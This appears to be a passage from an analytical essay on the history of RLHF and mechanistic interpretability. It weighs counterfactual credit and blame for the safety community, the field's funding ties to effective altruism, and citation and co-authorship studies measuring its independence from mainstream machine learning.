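Christiano doesn't claim much credit of this kind. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that, as AI advanced, it became increasingly certain that people would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver in a later footnote, didn't believe it. Oliver argued that no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half,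 but it was more than two years, which helps his argument. He also remembered people defending their RLHF research to him by saying it might well not happen without them.

Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it. His best example was John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have made that move without any earlier RLHF work, and would then have developed RLHF or something equally good. Oliver countered that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

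The 2017 paper's reference list gives each of them some support. Schulman was the lead author of the paper on the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano and his co-authors used for their simulated robots, so he clearly had the skills. He also co-wrote *Concrete problems in AI safety* with Amodei and Christiano. He might well have developed RLHF by himself, but that wouldn't show that the method would have been developed without the safety community.

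As a better test, Oliver asked for an RLHF team elsewhere that didn't owe its existence to Christiano or his colleagues. There were few places left to look for one. DeepMind had employed three of the 2017 authors and later hired Irving, and Anthropic had taken people from OpenAI. Any laboratory could also read the published papers, so it didn't need to invent the method. But if Oliver is right, hardly anyone outside this circle acted on those papers for years, so other companies would probably have taken even longer to invent the method themselves.

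Christiano can answer that others were slow to work on RLHF because it didn't matter yet. He and his colleagues started early, before it had much commercial value, and he thought other people would have got to it once it did.

### Language researchers and the "shadowy field"

Researchers at Meta provide some evidence from outside this circle. In *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on a family of language models, they recalled that many of them had first preferred to train the model on answers written by people. Reinforcement learning was known to be unstable and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. They changed their minds when it proved very effective, especially for the time and money it took.

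This was at least five years after Christiano's conversations with sceptics, and some of the doubts had evidently lasted. Meta's experience also reversed the old objection that human judgments were too expensive to train on. The *Llama 2* researchers found that they got more out of their annotators by asking them to compare two answers than by asking them to write good ones. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns from the bad answers as well as the good. Such a model also can't easily become better than the best annotators, whereas people comparing answers can recognise a better one than they could have written.

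Lambert thought the Meta team sounded sceptical and surprised. In Latent Space's interview *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, he added that every major company without an RLHF team was realising it needed one. He was also surprised by how little reinforcement learning research had followed the style of the 2017 paper in the six years since. If academics didn't rush to do this kind of work after someone had shown it was possible, it is hard to believe they were about to do it in 2017.

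Safety researchers probably brought RLHF to language models earlier than others would have, perhaps by years, though the evidence for this is indirect. There is much less reason to think that nobody else would ever have done it. Meta's researchers didn't need to worry about superintelligence to see the value of RLHF once they tried it.

The answer also depends on what people would have used in the meantime. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compared two OpenAI models from 2022. The first was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and its successor was trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the successor was a real but modest improvement. One person who used the models most days agreed that the bigger jump had come with the first model. Another had found that model unimpressive in conversation and thought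 ChatGPT was much better at launch. Neither user could isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things as well.

Oliver later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test case. Relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, he treated it as an example of what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and he thought the result was commercially hopeless. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since Google's LaMDA had managed without RLHF and didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did.

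OpenAI's cruder method for the earlier model still relied on people rating a model's answers, and some participants counted it as a kind of RLHF. If that method was the likely substitute, human feedback would have reached chatbots in some form anyway, and the safety researchers brought forward only the reward model and the reinforcement learning. That is a narrower achievement than either Alexander or Oliver has in mind.

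### Credit and blame depend on the same guess

Suppose that without the safety community, language models would have had RLHF in 2022 instead of 2019. The community would then deserve credit for three extra years of whatever good RLHF did, and blame for three extra years of whatever harm it did, including any push it gave to the race between AI companies. If the gap was only three weeks, the community deserves little of either. People who say that others would have done it anyway are arguing that the gap was short, so they must discount both the credit and the blame.

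Some of the critics' positions therefore contradict each other. An academic critic who says that RLHF was an obvious next step that universities or companies would soon have taken can't also say that safety researchers set off the commercial race by inventing it. Oliver, one of the harshest judges of the developers' work, blames RLHF for speeding up AI, so he has to think that they made a large difference. This makes his argument one of the best cases for giving them counterfactual credit for RLHF.

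Advocates have the same problem in reverse. Their easiest defence against the charge that safety researchers sped up AI is that RLHF was coming anyway, but this weakens the claim that those researchers made a difference. Advocates can still say that Christiano and his co-authors did the work first. Scientists usually give credit on that basis, and Darwin still gets credit for natural selection even though Wallace thought of it too. But effective altruists have particular reason to care about what would have happened otherwise, because they aim to do the most good they can with their resources. Alexander's entry on RLHF is based on who did the work or paid for it, which is much easier to show than that RLHF depended on them.

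One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that bringing something forward is a real effect, and the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He also said that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the work bad overall.

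This lets Christiano claim some credit without accepting equal blame, because the same three years could help safety research a lot and the AI industry very little. He thought they did, since RLHF let safety researchers start on harder problems when it hardly affected anyone's profits. But he conceded that most of the follow-up techniques he had hoped for didn't work well on models as large as GPT-3, and that he had misjudged the size of model they needed by a factor of about a hundred. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since safety researchers could have waited for other people to build RLHF and spent the time on something else.

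Christiano and Oliver also tried to quantify the harm. Oliver estimated that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by a week or two. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go disproportionately to the most dangerous kind of research. In his later footnote, Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

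These estimates are guesses by two people who had been arguing about the subject for years, and they are much less precise than they look. They explain how Christiano can think that RLHF was both worth doing early and not very harmful, because he believes that large trends in computing and investment matter much more than any one technique. Anyone who shares that belief should not worry much about the damage RLHF did, but should also find it strange to call RLHF one of a movement's greatest achievements.

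Christiano thought there was a better case for blaming safety researchers for the language models themselves than for RLHF, because some of them had helped train those models. He denied that GPT began as an alignment project, and credited its underlying design to ordinary language researchers at Google and its training method to Radford. Amodei has said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of safety research. Both accounts can be true if Radford started the work and safety researchers helped scale it up. If so, their help with scaling may have mattered more than RLHF, for better or worse.

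## What one technique can show about a whole field

Advocates and critics both want to use the history of RLHF to judge the AI safety field as a whole. But each version of that history is evidence for the field's independence in one sense and against it in the other.

| If RLHF is... | Independence from effective altruism | Independence from mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| a safety invention | Weaker, because the field's best-known method came from people close to the movement | Stronger, because the field produced a method that everyone else adopted |
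| an academic continuation | Stronger, because researchers with no stake in the movement had the same idea | Weaker, because the field applied other people's ideas |

An advocate who calls RLHF a safety invention can argue that the safety field has ideas of its own. If the inventors were effective altruists, as Scott Alexander says, the advocate can also argue that the field's best-known method came out of effective altruism. That suits Alexander, but an advocate who wants to keep the field separate from effective altruism would have to explain away Christiano's ties to the movement.

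Critics who call RLHF a continuation of academic work have the opposite difficulty. They may want to say that the field is both derivative and captured by effective altruism, but an idea that university researchers developed by themselves did not come from the movement. They can still argue that effective altruists fund most of the people who now do this work. That may well be right, but nobody can establish it from the publication dates of papers from 2011 and 2012.

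The actual history falls between the two rows of the table, so it modestly supports both kinds of independence, though this conclusion covers only one technique.

### A technique chosen because it succeeded

A single example can refute a universal claim. RLHF is a counterexample to the claim that safety researchers have never given mainstream machine learning anything useful, and to the claim that all the field's methods began inside it. But most people in this dispute want to say what the field usually does, and for that they need to know how many projects produced nothing useful.

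Suppose a field runs 200 research projects, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of producing a method that everyone adopts. The chance of at least one such success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A field in which half the projects succeed would almost certainly have one too, so someone who hears only about the success can barely tell which kind of field produced it.

Advocates picked RLHF because ChatGPT had made it famous. They don't usually mention debate between AI systems, the technique Geoffrey Irving hoped to move on to, because it never became a standard part of training chatbots. Critics also had reason to focus on RLHF, because its academic origins are unusually well documented. The argument would probably have gone differently if it had started from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, and its mathematical work on how an ideal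 agent should reason. Critics would have had more trouble finding close predecessors to that work, and advocates would have struggled to find a company that used it.

The same kind of selection can affect research about the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how alignment researchers think about value, based on a close reading of 94 papers. It started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each. These were the 2017 paper, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, and two papers from Anthropic, one of which was also about RLHF. This is a reasonable way to study the most influential work, but if someone used the sample to measure how central RLHF is to alignment research, the choice of starting papers would largely determine the result.

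### Where an idea came from and who pays for it now

Francis Galton worked out the statistical ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity in the nineteenth century. He also coined the word "eugenics". Medical researchers who use regression today don't have to share his views, because the method's validity depends on the mathematics. In the same way, having effective altruists among its authors doesn't make RLHF better or worse at training chatbots.

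A field's sources of support can also change after it starts. It may begin in universities and come to rely on one donor, or begin with one donor and later find others. Who funds and employs AI safety researchers today is therefore better evidence of whether the field still depends on effective altruism. Transformer collected some of this evidence for its article on the field's insularity.

US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most nonprofits turn to private donors, who very often have strong ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". A small circle of donors close to the movement also supports many of the programmes that train new alignment researchers. METR, a nonprofit that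 tests advanced AI models, has hired people from funders and recruiting organisations connected with the movement, and its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Transformer's concern is that the ties at least look like conflicts of interest, and that a few ideas can come to dominate such a small community.

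The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This funding makes it hard to dismiss the article as an attack by outsiders, but it is a small example of the problem the article describes.

All this counts more against the field's independence from effective altruism than anything in the history of RLHF. But it concerns people and money, and researchers who depend on too few funders can still have sound ideas. Moving the research to universities wouldn't necessarily make it more independent, because Coefficient Giving also funds universities.

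Transformer also describes how safety researchers publish. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't submit work to the usual machine learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. So some researchers post their findings on LessWrong, an online forum where colleagues respond within days, but this gives outsiders less chance to point out that somebody has already done the work.

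### Interpretability as a second case

Academics have made this same complaint about mechanistic interpretability, probably the safety community's best-known line of research after RLHF. Researchers in this area try to work out the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while studying image-recognition networks at OpenAI. Most researchers in that area explained a network's decision by highlighting the pixels that had influenced it, so tracing how the network's parts worked together was new. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been studying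 how such models work internally since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. To them, the newcomers' programme was a direct continuation of existing work.

Some of the NLP researchers were annoyed. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing tests what information a network's internal activity contains. Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

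According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. They had some grounds for this, since NLP researchers had described individual components that behaved predictably, whereas Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of components worked together. For example, a language model that has read "ABABA" can predict "B" because some components find an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it.

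In other cases the influence of earlier work is clear. One of the newcomers' most popular tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's tangled activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that it builds directly on decades of work in sparse coding, and cite papers going back to 1996.

Interpretability has a history similar to RLHF's. Academics had many of the early ideas, and safety researchers took them further and gave the subject the name that caught on. Effective altruist charities also gave millions in grants for it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, a more direct financial role than the movement had in the 2017 paper. The main difference is that Christiano and his co-authors cited the academics they built on, while some interpretability researchers seem not to have known they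 had academic predecessors.

Interpretability is famous too, so adding it to RLHF doesn't remove the problem of selection. But it shows how much a judgement about novelty depends on which neighbouring field is used for comparison, since Olah's approach was new in image recognition but already familiar in NLP.

RLHF also looks older when traced through NLP research. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) notes that NLP researchers have long used programs to score generated text, for example by counting the words a machine translation shares with a human one. By 2016 some were using these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, first for translation and soon for captions and summaries. Their models learned to score well with clumsy text, so the researchers added other rewards or mixed in ordinary training. According to Gehrmann, the InstructGPT paper cites none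 of this work.

The two methods were different, because the early scores measured resemblance to a human-written text rather than people's preferences. But the InstructGPT researchers faced a similar problem, with models exploiting their scores, and they also mixed in some of the original training. NLP researchers therefore have a fair complaint about the missing citations.

### Counting academics and effective altruists

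It is hard to divide the credit between academia and the safety community because some people belong to both. Yoav Artzi of Cornell was one of the academics who said in 2023 that an ability attributed to language models was probably not new. The year before, Open Philanthropy had included him in its grants for research on human feedback. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors' background and professional networks, so two nearly identical papers could count towards different communities. Saphra has since co-written a survey with Barez and colleagues that treats the two traditions as parts of one history.

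One effective altruist, writing on the movement's main forum, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety without calling it that. The estimate starts with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then requires four guesses:

- C: the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- S: the share that makes present-day systems safer.
- CS: the share of capability research that also helps with present-day safety.
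- SL: the share of present-day safety research that also helps with much more advanced AI.

The share of academic research that counts towards the long-term problem is then

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

As an illustration, if C is 90 per cent, S and CS are 5 per cent each, and SL is 10 per cent, the relevant share is 0.0045 + 0.005, or 0.95 per cent. With 90,000 academics, that comes to 855 people. The forum post assumed that such research is 80 per cent less effective than research aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 171 people. For comparison, it cited a list of about 110 researchers who published safety work in 2019, most of them in or near the movement. It concluded that academics probably contribute at least as much as the movement does, to within an order of magnitude.

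The result depends heavily on the guesses. If SL is 1 per cent instead of 10, the 171 people become 17. One commenter thought that researchers who didn't have catastrophe in mind might be 10 to 98 per cent less useful, which on the same figures would leave between 770 people and 17.

Another commenter guessed that the movement's researchers had done about 70 per cent of the work by value, because alignment needs people who are actually trying to solve it. They also noted that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but named two from the movement in a single year that seemed more important. Someone else objected that mainstream research tends to improve AI's capabilities at least as fast as its safety.

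Someone installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics also objected, from the other side, that the estimate left out companies. This person had to build further models just to check that a scan showed the right part of the body. The estimate's author eventually decided that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

Perhaps a third of the movement's safety work took place at universities. The post credited all of it to effective altruism to avoid double-counting. If it had credited the university work to academia instead, academia's share would have been larger, even though the work was the same.

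Counting the safety community by itself isn't easy either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the community had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research, but a reader objected that the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* puts the number working on governance and strategy between 51 and 359.

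### Studies of the published literature

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted papers by subject instead of by community. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, up to November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383, leaving out any not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI.

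Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh divided the papers among eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a program learns to classify things from mislabelled examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers on human extinction. They conclude that AI safety extends an older engineering tradition, like the one that makes aircraft safe, and that people can take part without worrying about extinction.

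If the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed represent the safety field, most of the field is independent of effective altruism, and RLHF is a small part of it. But a search for the word "robust" was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering, and both advocates and critics could reasonably answer that they wouldn't count a paper about mislabelled examples as part of the safety field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most unreviewed papers, where the safety community publishes much of its work.

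Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom in the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. They also found that chains of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

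Some of their other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller take the connection between the two sides to be fragile because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between them. With shuffled labels the figure is still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both sides. If half the authors belong to neither a purely safety nor a purely ethics group, it is hard to see how 83.1 per cent of collaborations could take place within those groups, so the calculation may have left many of these people out.

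Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics, but the dispute over RLHF is more about safety and mainstream machine learning. Gehrmann's study is closer to that dispute. He examined up to 300 papers a year, from 2021 to 2025, on reward models and on the programs that score generated text. Fewer than 10 per cent of the citations went from one subject to the other, while almost 40 per cent of the citations in the reward-model papers went to related work on rewards and reinforcement learning.

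Gehrmann thinks this neglect has a downside. In a test where programs had to choose the better of two translations, a small, three-year-old scoring program was right 86 per cent of the time for English-to-Chinese translations, compared with 80 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The small program did far worse than GPT-4o on Chinese-to-English translations, so the older tools are not always better.

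Researchers across the industry now work on reward models, so the safety community isn't solely to blame for insular citation in that research. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, papers in the much larger fields of NLP, machine learning and computer vision also cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by chance. A critic who finds that safety researchers mostly cite one another would still need to show that they do so more than researchers in other fields.

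### Evidence that would bear on the whole field

A better study would choose its examples without knowing how they turned out. It could adapt the preregistered protocol in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls for a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers across RLHF, safety testing, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. Two people check each paper and record whether each of five features is present.

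That study is about research standards, such as whether others can reproduce a result, but its method would also work for studying independence. Researchers could record whether each paper had a close precedent outside the safety field, whether it cited that precedent, whether outsiders went on to use the result, and who paid for the work. The first three would help show how independent the field is from mainstream machine learning, and the last how independent it is from effective altruism.

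The sample would have to be larger. If 15 out of 30 papers had an outside precedent, the true share for the field could plausibly be between 32 and 68 per cent. With 200 out of 400, the range would be 45 to 55 per cent. The sample should also include forum posts and unfinished funded projects, because many failures never become conference papers.

Researchers could study timing in the same way. Any estimate of how much later RLHF would have arrived without the safety community is mostly guesswork. But sometimes other people independently reach the same result as safety researchers, and then the gap is on record. With fifty such cases, researchers could see whether the safety community tends to get there first, and by how much.

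A field's dependence on effective altruism is easiest to test when the movement stops funding it. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the alignment community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers would leave and some generous funding would disappear, but other researchers would carry on. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject, but a company's change of plan is weak evidence of what would happen without effective altruism. Following researchers whose grants from the movement had ended, and counting how many found other funding for the same work, would be more informative.
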